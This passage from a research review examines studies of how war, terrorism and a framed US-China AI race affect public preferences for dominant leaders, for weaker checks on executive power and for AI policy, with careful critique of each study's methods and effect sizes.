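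The war text had the largest effect on people who scored low on RWA. Compared with peace, war multiplied the odds of choosing a dominant face by about 2.2 for people at the bottom of the scale and by about 1.3 for people at the top. This fits the pattern in the studies that Schnelle and colleagues reviewed. High scorers could have shifted further, because even the most authoritarian volunteers chose the dominant face only a little more than half the time. If the result carries over to AI, a frightening story about China would have the most effect on people who don't normally admire tough leaders.

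Comparisons between countries provide much weaker evidence. Laustsen and colleagues correlated the control group's average preference for dominance in each country, measured in two ways, with six indicators covering past wars, military spending, and worry about war and terrorism. Three of the 12 correlations were significant. People in countries that spend more of their national income on the military liked dominant faces more, and stated preferences for dominance were stronger in countries with more armed conflicts and in those with higher military spending per head.

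Three out of 12 is more than chance would usually produce, but the three don't show a clear pattern. The link with military spending as a share of national income became uncertain once the researchers accounted for similarities between neighbouring countries. Worry about war and terrorism, the indicator closest to the hypothesis, had no reliable link with either measure. The preference for tough leaders could also cause the spending, since voters who like such leaders may elect governments that buy more weapons. The researchers treat this test as an exploratory extra.

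### Dominance, or anyone who will take charge

The conflict hypothesis would be wrong if danger made people want more leadership of every kind. Jiménez and colleagues had linked worry about war to approval of both strong leaders and experts, and they found the same pattern for money worries. People who feared losing their jobs, or who had recently gone without food or medicine, were more likely to approve of both. Hunger had the largest effect of any worry in the analysis. Other researchers had argued that economic insecurity pushes people towards dominant leaders in particular, and had used this to explain support for Donald Trump. These figures suggest that insecurity may instead increase the wish for leadership in general.

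There are reasons to be careful with this finding. As Jiménez and colleagues admit, the two survey questions describe a dictator and a technocrat, and do not ask whether people value force or skill in a leader. Worries about conflict, taken without the economic ones, helped to predict approval of a strong leader but not of experts. Also, for all eight worries about money and conflict in the analysis, the published estimates for wanting a strong leader and for wanting experts agree to two decimal places. Two different questions would seldom produce that, so the claim that the associations are equally strong needs checking against the data.

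In the experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, imagined war raised the wish for a dominant leader, lowered the wish for a warm one by 0.03, and left the wish for a competent one unchanged. This suggests that war makes people want dominance in particular, rather than leadership in general. The wish for competence had little room to rise, since its average was already 0.93 out of 1. The fall in warmth is better evidence, because a general wish for leadership should not make people want warmth less.

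In *An Experimental Examination of Demand-Side Preferences for Female and Male National Leaders*, Murray and Carroll (2020) found a similar result without showing people faces. In a nationally representative online survey in 2012, 826 Americans imagined the leader they would want during a war, in peacetime, after a natural disaster that required co-operation, or with no situation given. They described this leader in their own words, then rated how well ten descriptions fitted, from 1 to 7. Compared with peace, war raised ratings of "dominant" by 0.40 and "physically imposing/intimidating" by 0.36. Compared with no situation, it raised "physically imposing/intimidating" by 0.44 and "dominant" by a marginally significant 0.24. War made no reliable difference to "competent", "intelligent", "friendly" or "dependable".

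The "dominant" ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, so a rise of 0.40 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is close to the fifth of a standard deviation for trait ratings in the 25-country study, despite the representative sample and different task. This removes much of the worry about student samples, at least for Americans. It also suggests that the estimate of half a standard deviation for faces is the less trustworthy one.

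Murray and Carroll mainly studied formidability, the bodily size and strength that would help someone win a fight. They distinguish it from dominance, since a small person with a powerful office can still frighten people. Modern presidents do not fight in battle, so they interpret the wartime preference for physically imposing leaders as a leftover from ancestral life. The same leftover could in principle affect preferences in an AI race, where a leader's physique matters even less. But their disaster scenario gives a reason not to assume so. The war scenario made people want a more dominant leader than the disaster scenario did, and an AI accident that hurt several countries at once would look more like a disaster than a war.

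### Guessing the purpose, and voting for faces

A volunteer who reads that the country is at war, and then sees ten pairs in which one version of a man always looks tougher, may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Laustsen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one of the three texts and didn't know that others were reading something different. They add that the RWA results and the country comparisons support the same conclusion, as does earlier research with designs that make the researchers' expectations harder to guess.

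The reply that each person saw only one text is partly persuasive, because this removes the most obvious clue in the 2007 experiment, where the same people voted for both a wartime and a peacetime leader. But a person can guess the purpose of a war text without knowing that a peace text exists. The RWA results don't help much either, since they concern people's dispositions and can't show that the war text changed their real preferences. The pattern of the results is a better defence. Someone trying to please the researchers would find it easiest to tick "dominant" on a list of traits, yet the effect was smaller there than on the faces. Guessing may have inflated the result, but it is unlikely to have produced all of it.

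The harder objection is that nobody votes for a face alone. Laustsen and colleagues agree that their task does not model a democratic election, because voters never choose between two versions of the same man. They claim only that the psychological process it detects may also be at work in real elections, alongside many others. There is a little evidence that people's choices of face are related to their political views. *Non-political anger shifts political preferences towards stronger leaders* cites research in which people who picked stronger-looking faces were also more likely to approve of a leader who can ignore parliament and elections.

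Berinsky, Chatfield and Lenz (2020), in *Facial Dominance and Electoral Success in Times of War and Peace*, tested whether the wartime preference for dominant faces appears in real votes. They first repeated the earlier survey experiments and also found that people preferred dominant faces when they had war in mind. They then examined US Senate elections and concluded that the finding "may not generalize to the real world", and that further information about the candidates may quickly erode the preference. This seriously weakens any prediction about elections. It does less to weaken the link between conflict and wanting a dominant leader, because voters can want a tougher leader and still judge toughness by a candidate's record rather than their face.

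However, party loyalty affects how voters judge a politician's toughness from their record. Jiménez and colleagues found that in 2016, Americans tended to see whichever of Trump and Hillary Clinton shared their ideology as prestigious, meaning someone others follow out of admiration, and the other as dominant. Two voters who both wanted a dominant leader against China might therefore disagree about which candidate that was. Ideology also predicted the choice between Trump and Clinton better than economic insecurity did.

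### Anger without an enemy

Laustsen and Petersen's result from Crimea suggested that anger, more than fear, makes people prefer dominant leaders. *Non-political anger shifts political preferences towards stronger leaders* tested whether anger unrelated to politics would have the same effect. In two online experiments, with 194 and 647 people, volunteers chose between pairs of computer-generated faces in a pretend national election. They then had ten seconds for each of 28 anagrams, 15 of which had no solution, and were told they had scored below average. Afterwards they chose between the faces again and rated how angry, anxious and attentive they had felt.

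The anagrams didn't change the average choice. The predicted chance of choosing a stronger leader, which here meant a more dominant and less trustworthy face, was 35% both before and after the anagrams in the smaller experiment and 36% in the larger. But people who reported more anger shifted slightly towards strong faces, by about one percentage point for each standard deviation of anger. Reported anxiety was not linked to a similar shift.

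That is weak support for a causal claim. Everyone did the same anagrams, so the comparison between angrier and calmer people is only a correlation, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the larger experiment, which had a preregistered analysis, the link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for anxiety, attentiveness, politics, age and similar differences, though it remained significant when they pooled the two experiments. They note that the task may have made people feel helpless as well as angry, and that it may have affected only people who were already angry. The impossible anagrams also gave people no one to blame, and anger at a foreign government may well have more political effect than anger at a puzzle.

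## Surveys taken during real wars

Ukrainians who answered questionnaires in March 2022 were living through a Russian invasion, and many reported that Russian forces had attacked them. A real war causes stronger anger, grief and fear than reading about an imagined one. It also lasts long enough for researchers to return weeks later and see whether people still want the same kind of leader.

The effect of a real war on public opinion is hard to measure because there is no ready comparison group. Researchers cannot randomly choose which Ukrainians Russia invades, and Ukrainians differ from people in a peaceful country in other ways besides the war. There are two ways around this. Researchers can ask people living through a war to imagine peace, or they can use surveys that happened to be under way elsewhere when the war began and compare people who answered just before with people who answered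 just after.

### Asking Ukrainians to imagine peace

*What traits do citizens value in leaders during war* (Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,081 adults aged 18 to 55 in Ukrainian cities of at least 50,000 people. The polling firm Info Sapiens interviewed them between 9 and 12 March 2022, about two weeks into the invasion, and reached 811 of them again in April. In March, half of them, chosen at random, were asked to think about electing a new leader "right now". The rest were asked to imagine that peace had returned and that Ukraine's neighbours no longer threatened it. In April everyone answered the "right now" version.

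Participants rated the same seven traits as in the 25-country study, and the researchers averaged the ratings into three scores from 0 to 1:

| Trait | War group, March | War group, April | War group compared with peace group, March | People who imagined peace in March, change by April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.89 | 0.91 | -0.022 | -0.009 (not significant) |
| Warmth | 0.70 | 0.67 | -0.039 | -0.058 |
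| Dominance | 0.53 | 0.52 | +0.033 | +0.048 |

Even with Russian troops outside Kyiv, people rated competence well above warmth, and warmth well above dominance. The dominance score of 0.53 is about 4.2 on the original 1-to-7 scale, barely above the neutral midpoint, while the competence score is about 6.3.

War changed preferences in the direction the conflict hypothesis predicts, but only slightly. The preference for dominance rose by 0.033, which is a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. Because war also lowered the preference for warmth, warmth's lead over dominance shrank from roughly 0.24 among people imagining peace to 0.17 among those thinking about the war. The lead would have had to shrink more than three times as much for dominance to match warmth. Competence kept nearly all of its lead over dominance.

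The larger figure of 0.048 comes from comparing the same people when they imagined peace in March and when they thought about the real war in April. This removes differences between individuals, but a month of war passed in between. Among people who thought about the war both times, the dominance score hardly changed, so the passing month probably didn't cause the rise. Their warmth score fell by 0.03, however, so about half of the 0.058 fall in warmth may have happened anyway.

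These effects are close to the 0.04 that imagined war produced in the 25-country study, which eases the worry that volunteers in peaceful countries were only play-acting. The comparison is slightly inexact, though, because the studies classified the wish for a "strong" leader differently. The 25-country study counted it towards dominance. In Ukraine, people who wanted a "strong" leader also tended to want a competent and trustworthy one, so the researchers counted it towards competence. Ukrainians who tell a pollster they want a strong leader may therefore mean a capable one.

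The experiment may also understate the invasion's effect. People under bombardment can't fully imagine peace, and the researchers had no pre-invasion answers to the same questions. But if danger itself made people want a dominant leader, those living where Russia attacked most should have wanted one most, and Laustsen and colleagues mostly found no such link. In one of the two waves, people in the more heavily attacked regions wanted a dominant leader slightly less, though the researchers treat this as suggestive because they had only 25 regions to compare. Van Vugt, Mazepus and colleagues (2022) point out in *War and the Preference for a Strong Leader* that Info Sapiens also failed to reach some people who had fled abroad or were in areas of intense fighting.

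If an invasion moves the wish for dominance by 3 to 5% of the scale, reading a paragraph about a technology race is unlikely to move it more.

### Anger and fear

The researchers also used the panel to test whether anger or fear goes with wanting a dominant leader. In both waves, people reported how often in the past week they had felt angry, hostile or disgusted, and how often they had felt afraid, frightened or scared. The researchers then checked whether people whose feelings changed between March and April also changed their minds about leaders. This comparison rules out explanations based on fixed characteristics, such as sex or upbringing.

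A rise in anger was associated with a stronger wish for dominance. Moving from one end of the anger scale to the other would correspond to a rise of 0.099 in that wish, though few people's anger changes that much in a month. The equivalent figure for fear was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Anger also went with a stronger preference for warmth and competence (the corresponding figures were 0.091 and 0.072), so it did not single out dominance as the theory says it should. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that angry Ukrainians knew their country needed allies and wanted a leader who could win them over. Another possible explanation is that people who are worked up agree more strongly with any questionnaire item. The study also did not assign emotions at random, so something that happened to a person between March and April could have changed both their mood and their opinion of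 leaders.

Ukrainians' ratings of their president fit the conflict hypothesis poorly. Trust in Volodymyr Zelenskyy rose from 30% in December 2020 to over 80% in March 2022, according to Van Vugt and colleagues, yet Ukrainians rated him as highly competent, highly warm and only moderately dominant. The rise in trust fits the rally effect, but it also means people may have described an idealised Zelenskyy when asked about an ideal leader. The researchers checked for signs of this by testing whether the war and peace instructions changed how people rated him, and found that they did not.

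### Support for democracy during the war

The panel can't show whether people also wanted weaker checks on their leader, because none of the seven trait questions mentions parliament or the courts. Van Vugt and colleagues thought Ukraine could avoid authoritarian rule, partly because people who imagined peace again preferred a warmer leader.

*Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports three surveys of Ukrainians, 1,479 people in all, that measured identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group or an ideal. Fusion with democracy and fusion with Ukraine both rose at the start of the Russian offensive and fell once the war had become chronic. The early rise in fusion with democracy is the opposite of what one would expect if wanting toughness and wanting fewer checks on power were a single attitude.

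The evidence is thin, however. The samples were not representative, and each survey questioned different people. Men made up 64% of the first sample and 49% of the last, so part of the later fall could reflect who answered. Feeling at one with democracy also differs from having a view about what a president may do in wartime. ZOiS (2025), a research institute in Berlin, wrote that Ukrainians overwhelmingly recognise a need to support their elected authorities, and that the time to decide about elections would come after a stable peace. Someone who agrees with both points supports democracy but accepts a weaker check on those in power for now. A question about "democracy" would record only the support for democracy, so experiments that make voters choose between democratic and undemocratic candidates are a better test.

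Evidence from other European countries is clearer, though their people were watching the war from outside. *Do wars abroad affect attitudes at home* (Klymak and Vlandas, 2024) uses the European Social Survey, which was under way in eight countries, including Portugal, Norway, Greece and Montenegro, when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Because the timing of interviews had nothing to do with the invasion, people who answered shortly before it should resemble those who answered shortly after.

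After Russia invaded Ukraine, people attached more importance to living in a democracy and were less favourable to having a strong leader above the law. They were also temporarily less likely to say that a country needs loyalty towards its leaders. The question about a leader above the law comes close to measuring acceptance of weaker checks on power, and a frightening war moved people's answers towards stronger checks. This may be because Vladimir Putin was a vivid example of such a leader. The Iraq and Syrian wars had no significant effect on the same attitudes. The result comes mainly from Greece and Italy, which had much larger samples than the other six countries, and it may not hold for people whose own cities are under attack.

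### Handing power to a higher level

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state and the state made war", meaning that rulers who faced enemies had to bring taxes and soldiers under central control. The European Union (EU) offers a modern test of this idea. Its members have their own armies and could hand more power to a common authority, and the enemy is not a member. The EU is therefore a fair model for an AI authority shared among allies, but a poor one for a treaty that includes China.

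The clearest evidence of lasting change concerns Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Gehring (2022), in *Can External Threats Foster a European Union Identity*, compared EU countries that faced a high threat with others that faced a lower one. The details here come from the working-paper version, *External threats and group identity* (2021). The high-threat countries were Estonia and Latvia, which border mainland Russia and have large Russian minorities, and the comparison group was seven other eastern members with a similar communist past. After Crimea, attachment to the EU rose by 0.185 of a standard deviation in Estonia and Latvia and by 0.018 in the other seven. The difference between these changes, adjusted for differences between countries and years, puts the effect of the extra threat at about 0.17.

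The rise in attachment was more than three-quarters of the gap between member states beforehand. Support for a common defence policy and a common foreign policy also rose, while attachment to one's own nation or region did not change. The method assumes that the two groups would have kept following the same trend without the invasion, as they had before 2014. With only two threatened countries, a local event could still have caused part of the difference.

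The rise was broader after the full-scale invasion of 2022. In *Entangled fates*, Muhammad and Undzėnas (2025) used the same European Social Survey as Klymak and Vlandas, with 2,434 people in 15 countries who answered in the two weeks before or after the invasion. Support for taking European unification further rose by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose by 0.79 in countries outside the EU, which lacked its protection, and by 0.27 in countries inside it. Support returned to its old level after about three weeks.

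Muhammad and Undzėnas also disagree with Gehring about the cause. He attributes the change to a stronger sense of being European, but they found that the rise was just as large among people with little emotional attachment to Europe, and larger among people interested in politics. This suggests that many had concluded that a united Europe was safer. A larger survey of 26,502 people, reported in *Europeans' attitudes toward the EU following Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, found that support for the EU rose by 4 to 5 percentage points and that the rise grew over four weeks. Respondents were asked whether their country would be better off outside the EU, and people can want their country to stay in the EU without wanting the EU to have more power.

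Support for a shared army is a harder test, because states are most reluctant to give up control of their armies. Oana, Moise and Truchlewski (2025), in *Demand for EU Polity Building in the Shadow of the Russian Threat*, asked people in March, July and December 2022 whether the EU should create its own army. Just under 52% said yes, made up of 33% of all respondents who also wanted deeper European integration in general and 19% who wanted the army without it. Among people surveyed repeatedly in Germany, France, Italy, Hungary and Poland, the share wanting both fell from about 43% in March to 36% in July, then stabilised.

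People who felt more threatened by the war were more likely to want an EU army, but changes in how threatened a person felt did little to predict changes in their opinion. Satisfaction with the EU's military aid to Ukraine mattered more. The predicted chance of wanting both an army and deeper integration rose from 20% among the least satisfied to 50% among the most satisfied. People seem to give power to an authority they have seen do its job well, which would put a new AI body at a disadvantage because it would have no record.

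*European Public Opinion* (Borri, Isernia and colleagues, 2024) reports support in six countries for more defence capacity at EU level, but most people were unwilling to replace national armies with a single one. *Tilly versus Milward* (Moise, Truchlewski and Oana, 2024) reports an experiment run in seven countries in July 2022, using hypothetical scenarios that varied whether Russia went on to invade Moldova or Lithuania and whether the United States withdrew its support. People preferred strong co-ordination of national forces to an EU army, and the researchers concluded that an outside threat can hold back centralisation, at least in the short term. The states Charles Tilly studied grew out of weak units that could not defend themselves alone, whereas France and Poland already have armies and NATO behind them.

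European opinion has since moved further towards pooling defence, because Europeans were losing American protection as well as facing an enemy. In Le Grand Continent's *In the face of war and Trump* (2025), 60% of Europeans said they would trust a common European army most to keep their country safe, against 19% for a national army and 14% for an alliance such as NATO. The poll came weeks after Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled at the White House. ECFR's *Home alone* (June 2026), a poll of 19,481 people, found that trust in the United States had fallen to new lows and that Europeans accepted the need for more autonomous security, even if common debt paid for it. Americans who worry about Chinese AI have no protector to lose, so they have one less reason to want a shared authority.

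## Experiments on threat and weaker checks on power

Respondents to the Ukrainian surveys never had to compare a lawful leader with a lawless one. The closest test of whether threat makes voters accept weaker checks on power comes from the United States. In *Interstate Conflict Increases the Appeal of Undemocratic Candidates*, Frederiksen and Laustsen (2025) tested whether candidates who break democratic rules look more dominant, and whether that helps them when war threatens.

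### Rule-breaking as a sign of toughness

In 2020 and 2021 they ran two conjoint experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent saw ten pairs of invented candidates for state governor. A computer varied the candidates' age, gender, profession, party and policies, and whether they respected or violated democratic norms on elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Respondents then said, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that a candidate was "aggressive, threatening, and intimidating". Across 18,395 candidate ratings, candidates who violated democratic norms scored 20 percentage points higher than those who respected them.

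Some undemocratic candidates could look dominant almost by definition, because excusing the harassment of journalists, for example, is aggressive. Before the second experiment, the researchers therefore ran a pilot to see how aggressive 27 undemocratic behaviours seemed. They then included some that did not seem aggressive, such as stressing a lack of trust in election officials. Candidates who did only these milder things still looked more dominant.

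People also call politicians "threatening" when they dislike them, and respondents did dislike these candidates. Undemocratic behaviour lowered ratings of warmth, competence and the chance of voting for the candidate by 11 to 12 points each. Frederiksen and Laustsen point out that the effect on dominance was larger than any of these, so dislike probably doesn't explain all of that effect.

A later experiment gives a better idea of how much it explains. The undemocratic candidate scored 28 points higher on the same hostile words, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 26 to 30. He scored only 12 points higher, with an interval of 10 to 13, on "assertive", "dominant" and "tough-minded", which an admirer might also use. Respondents answered these milder questions after some unrelated ones, so forgetting may explain part of the drop. Even so,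 12 points seems the better estimate of how much tougher rule-breaking makes a politician look.

### A candidate from the voter's own party

The later experiment, in December 2023, was the main one. The polling firm YouGov showed 2,611 Americans a potential presidential candidate called Thomas Johnson, who always belonged to the respondent's own party. For some respondents, Johnson's record included executive orders to get round Congress and restrictions on media that criticised the government. For the others, he was willing to work with Congress and thought critical media deserved respect.

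After rating Johnson's character, respondents read a short text describing an escalating conflict with China over Taiwan, an escalating conflict with Russia over Ukraine, or a time of peace. The researchers introduced the conflict after the candidate so that people would form an impression of him before they knew what he would have to handle. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how capable Johnson would be of handling the situation and how likely they were to vote for him.

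The hypothesis concerns an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose that in peacetime the democratic Johnson averages 6 out of 10 and the undemocratic one 4, a penalty of 2 points for breaking the rules. If they average 6 and 5 under threat, the penalty shrinks to 1 point, and the interaction is the 1-point difference between the two penalties.

The real penalty for breaking democratic rules did shrink under threat. Respondents who read about peace strongly preferred the democratic Johnson, both as a leader and as someone to vote for. The preference was significantly weaker on both questions among those who read about China or Russia, two groups the researchers had planned in advance to analyse together. Respondents as a whole still preferred the democratic candidate, so threat made them mind rule-breaking less but did not make them want it.

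The effect of threat differed greatly by party. Under threat, Republicans' preference for the democratic Johnson vanished. Independents came to see the two versions as equally capable but still preferred to vote for the democratic one, and Democrats moved only a little. Republicans do not seem to care less about executive orders or press freedom in general, because the parties did not differ in peacetime. The researchers had planned to compare the parties but had made no prediction about the result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

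Frederiksen and Laustsen believe that threatened voters value toughness and tolerate rule-breaking to get it. The ratings fit this explanation. In peacetime, people who saw Johnson as more dominant thought him no more capable and were less likely to vote for him. Under threat, those who did thought him more capable and were more likely to vote for him. But Frederiksen and Laustsen did not randomly assign these perceptions, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

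Another explanation is that voters want the rule-breaking itself. Someone who has just read that China may attack Taiwan might like executive orders because they think Congress is too slow. If voters want toughness, a candidate who talks tough about China and obeys Congress would satisfy them just as well, but if they want speed, they may be ready to let any president make decisions about AI without Congress. Frederiksen and Laustsen acknowledge that conflict may affect voters in ways other than the one they propose, and suggest testing dominant candidates who respect democracy. Their experiment also can't show whether voters forgave the executive orders or the press restrictions, because it paired the two.

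### What a fictional candidate leaves out

A text about an AI race would probably have a smaller effect, for two reasons. First, the comparison was between threat and peace rather than threat and an ordinary day, and in the 25-country study imagined war made less difference when compared with a neutral text. Second, the threat was military. A report that Chinese models have caught up with American ones is much less alarming than a looming war over Taiwan, and Frederiksen and Laustsen expect less alarming conflicts to have smaller effects.

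Holding the party constant keeps partisanship from confounding the results, but it makes the experiment more like a primary than a general election. In a general election, a voter who objects to their own party's undemocratic candidate has to vote for the other party to stop him. Frederiksen and Laustsen think people would then be even more forgiving of their own side, which is plausible given earlier research on partisan loyalty, but they didn't test it. Loyalty also makes people less forgiving of the other side. A Democrat deciding in 2026 whether Trump should bypass Congress to beat China is judging a president from the opposing party, and the experiment doesn't cover that situation.

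Respondents also answered minutes after a single reading, and they were judging a candidate rather than a policy. Voters tolerate many things in a candidate that they would reject as a permanent rule, so forgiving Thomas Johnson for his executive orders is different from wanting a law that gives the president sole authority over frontier AI.

Some evidence suggests that people give up limits on a leader more easily than other parts of democracy, even without a foreign threat. In *Elections Without Constraints?*, Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026) studied about 35,000 people in 32 countries and found that elections mattered more to them than constraints on the executive, especially when the alternative was a promise of prosperity. Politicians who describe an AI race usually promise wealth to the winner as well as warn of danger to the loser. If they persuade people to accept weaker checks,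 the promise may contribute as much as the threat.

### Terrorism and civil liberties

Researchers were studying whether frightened people accept fewer restraints on government long before anyone worried about an AI race, mostly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The political scientists Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister did much of the early experimental work. They began collecting data in the autumn of 2004, when officials had raised the terrorist alert shortly before the presidential election, according to Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009). They later extended their surveys and experiments to Mexico.

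Merolla and Zechmeister argue in *Democracy at Risk* that people under threat value strong leadership above party loyalty and see ordinary politicians as charismatic. They also argue that a wary public will sometimes go on giving such leaders more authority after an election, even when this weakens checks and balances. Schneier's *Public Reactions to Terrorist Threats* quotes their summary that preferences shifted away from civil liberties and towards protecting the homeland among supporters of all parties, both in the United States and elsewhere. Merolla and Zechmeister (2015) later wrote that some of these reactions may come more from fear than from reason.

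Some of Merolla and Zechmeister's participants were students. Their *Web Supplement B. Descriptive Statistics for Experimental Studies* lists support for a strong executive among the measures they used with about 290 Mexican students in 2006. They did at least measure the outcome directly, unlike most of the experiments on faces and leaders.

To judge how typical such results are, one needs a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, did this for 326 studies carried out between 1985 and 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. She expressed each result as a correlation:

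| Outcome | Average correlation with terrorism |
|---|---|
| Hostility to other groups | 0.126 |
| Conservative attitudes overall | 0.131 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.170 |
| Stricter security at the expense of civil liberties | 0.164 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.105 |
| Rallying to the nation and its leaders | 0.090 |

The overall figure for conservative attitudes includes the figures for authoritarianism, security and social dominance. Godefroidt considers all the main averages small. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of *r* corresponds to a gap of 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations, so 0.131 is a gap of about 0.26. When Americans rate their warmth towards the Republican Party from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is about 27 points, so terrorism would move a neutral person from 50 to about 57. The figure for security over civil liberties corresponds to a shift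 of about 9 points on a scale with the same spread.

Even that probably overestimates the effect of terrorism. Many of the studies compare people who worry about terrorism with people who don't, and the worriers may already have been more conservative. Studies that measured worry about terrorism found an average correlation of 0.158 with conservative attitudes. Those that used exposure to a particular attack, either through a news report or because it happened during a survey, found 0.072, or about 4 points on the 100-point scale. The correlation was also lower when at least a day passed before researchers asked their questions (0.084 against 0.137), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

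Godefroidt's results on rallying depend heavily on the United States and 11 September. The average correlation was 0.155 in the United States, 0.053 in most other countries and close to zero in Israel. It was 0.224 in studies of 11 September and 0.061 in the rest. Hostility to other groups was also about twice as strong in the United States and Israel as elsewhere, but conservative attitudes did not differ significantly by country. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, similarly doubt that attacks generally raise trust in institutions, because much of the European evidence came from unusual cases such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

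Islamist terrorism had a stronger link with conservative attitudes (0.130) than other terrorism did (0.076), so Godefroidt suggests that people may react less to violence itself than to violence by outsiders, often of low status. China is an outsider to Americans, so a story about Chinese AI might raise support for harsh measures more than a story about a dangerous American model. This is a guess, because China is also a great power and only a handful of the studies looked at anything other than Islamist terrorism.

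The civil-liberties question also differs from the question about AI. People who accept phone-tapping or detention to stop terrorists often expect those measures to be used on other people. A government that took control of AI could read or restrict what everyone, including its own supporters, does with it.

### Rejecting a leader above the law

The European response to the invasion of Ukraine was the opposite of the response in the American experiment. Barlow's *Eksterne truslers betydning for støtte til demokrati* (2026) used the same European Social Survey as Klymak and Vlandas, but with 13 countries instead of eight. It compared people who answered in the five days before the invasion with those who answered in the five days after, 1,315 in all. Acceptance of "a strong leader who is above the law" fell by 1.27 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a large drop given that the average was only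 2.21.

Trust in parliaments, parties and courts also fell, by 0.63 to 0.95 points, and people became less satisfied with their own country's democracy. Barlow found no change in how important they thought democracy was, perhaps because the average was already 9 out of 10. Frightened people can evidently lose faith in their institutions without wanting a ruler who overrides them. If the same holds for AI, a threatened public would doubt parliament's ability to regulate AI companies but still dislike the idea of a president with unlimited powers.

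These estimates are sensitive to the choice of window. When Barlow used a statistical rule to choose it, the window included people interviewed up to a month before or after the invasion, and none of the effects was significant. He fairly argues that people interviewed so far apart are less comparable, but an effect that faded within days would produce the same result.

Question wording may explain why the European and American results seem to disagree. The European question explicitly described a leader above the law, and Barlow concedes that many respondents may have pictured Putin. The American experiment described Thomas Johnson, a politician from the respondent's own party with two questionable acts in his record, without labelling him. Politicians who want more power to win an AI race will present themselves as Johnson was presented, not as leaders above the law, so the American experiment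 is the better guide to how voters would treat them. The European result suggests that opponents could respond by comparing the proposal with how Beijing governs.

### Threats that divide the public

People accept weaker checks more easily when they trust whoever would gain the power. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, used three kinds of test and found little support for some writers' hope that a rising China will unite Americans, as the Soviet Union is said to have done. Such unity would make that trust more common.

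She first measured how differently Republicans and Democrats in Congress spoke about countries that had provoked a crisis with the United States. The parties once spoke more alike during crises, but that pattern rested on a few cases before 1940 and has since disappeared. She then measured the gap between the parties' approval of the president in 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest was indistinguishable from chance.

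Her third test was an experiment in June 2019 with 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing about China. The others read a text, based on a real American intelligence report, about China's growing military, its spying and its ability to launch cyber attacks. Myrick attributed the text to "nonpartisan experts" for half of these readers and to the Trump administration for the rest.

The effect of the warning about China depended on who people thought it came from. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in seeing China as a threat was smallest among those who thought the warning came from experts. It was about three times as large among those who read nothing, and six times as large among those who thought the warning came from Trump's administration, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats didn't. The gap in willingness to use military force against China also roughly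 doubled when the warning came from Trump. Neither version made supporters of the two parties like each other more.

That may no longer hold, so a warning about the AI race from Trump, whose administration made the race official policy, might move Democrats as well as Republicans. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a version attributed to President Biden. They asked about four policies: higher military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. They estimated 24 effects, one for each combination of three messengers, four policies and two parties, and all were towards a tougher policy. Democrats moved even when the warning came from Trump, and Republicans even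 when it came from Biden.

Yeung and Xu attribute the difference to timing, since by 2023 both parties already saw China as a threat and had less reason to doubt whoever was warning them. Presumably for the same reason, the warnings did not significantly raise people's sense of threat. One of Myrick's results did replicate, as dislike of the other party did not fall on any of four measures. Americans may therefore agree about China and still refuse to give more power to a president they dislike.

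Support for strategic companies is the outcome in these experiments closest to AI policy, but it is still far from measuring support for control of AI. A respondent who wants Washington to subsidise chipmakers to compete with China has not said whether anyone should control what runs on the chips.

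## Experiments that describe AI as a race between states

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which they tell participants about a contest between countries over AI and then ask them what they want done. They have asked about military spending, weapons, personal data and the chances of a treaty, but hardly ever about who should control the technology.

### An arms race that everyone read about

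In 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, a research group then based at the University of Oxford. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. The text explained that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A computer then divided people into four groups of about 500. One group went straight to the questions, and each of the others first read a short news article:

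- In the nationalist article, a senior National Security Council official called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- The war-risk article used a quotation from Elon Musk to warn that the race made a catastrophic war more likely.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated the two statements, one about investing more in military AI and the other about working hard to co-operate with China. The second included examples, such as joint research by American and Chinese laboratories or common safety standards.

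The articles had little effect. The nationalist and common-humanity articles did not change people's answers on either military investment or co-operation. The war-risk article lowered agreement with military investment but did not raise agreement with co-operation. GovAI gives the fall as 27%, which is hard to interpret because people answered on a scale of agreement rather than yes or no. It may mean 0.27 of a point on that scale, which would be a modest shift.

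Even that one effect could be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The common-humanity article also warned of catastrophic war but had no such effect. Perhaps Musk persuaded people whom Hawking did not, or perhaps the appeal to humanity distracted readers from the danger, but chance explains the difference just as well.

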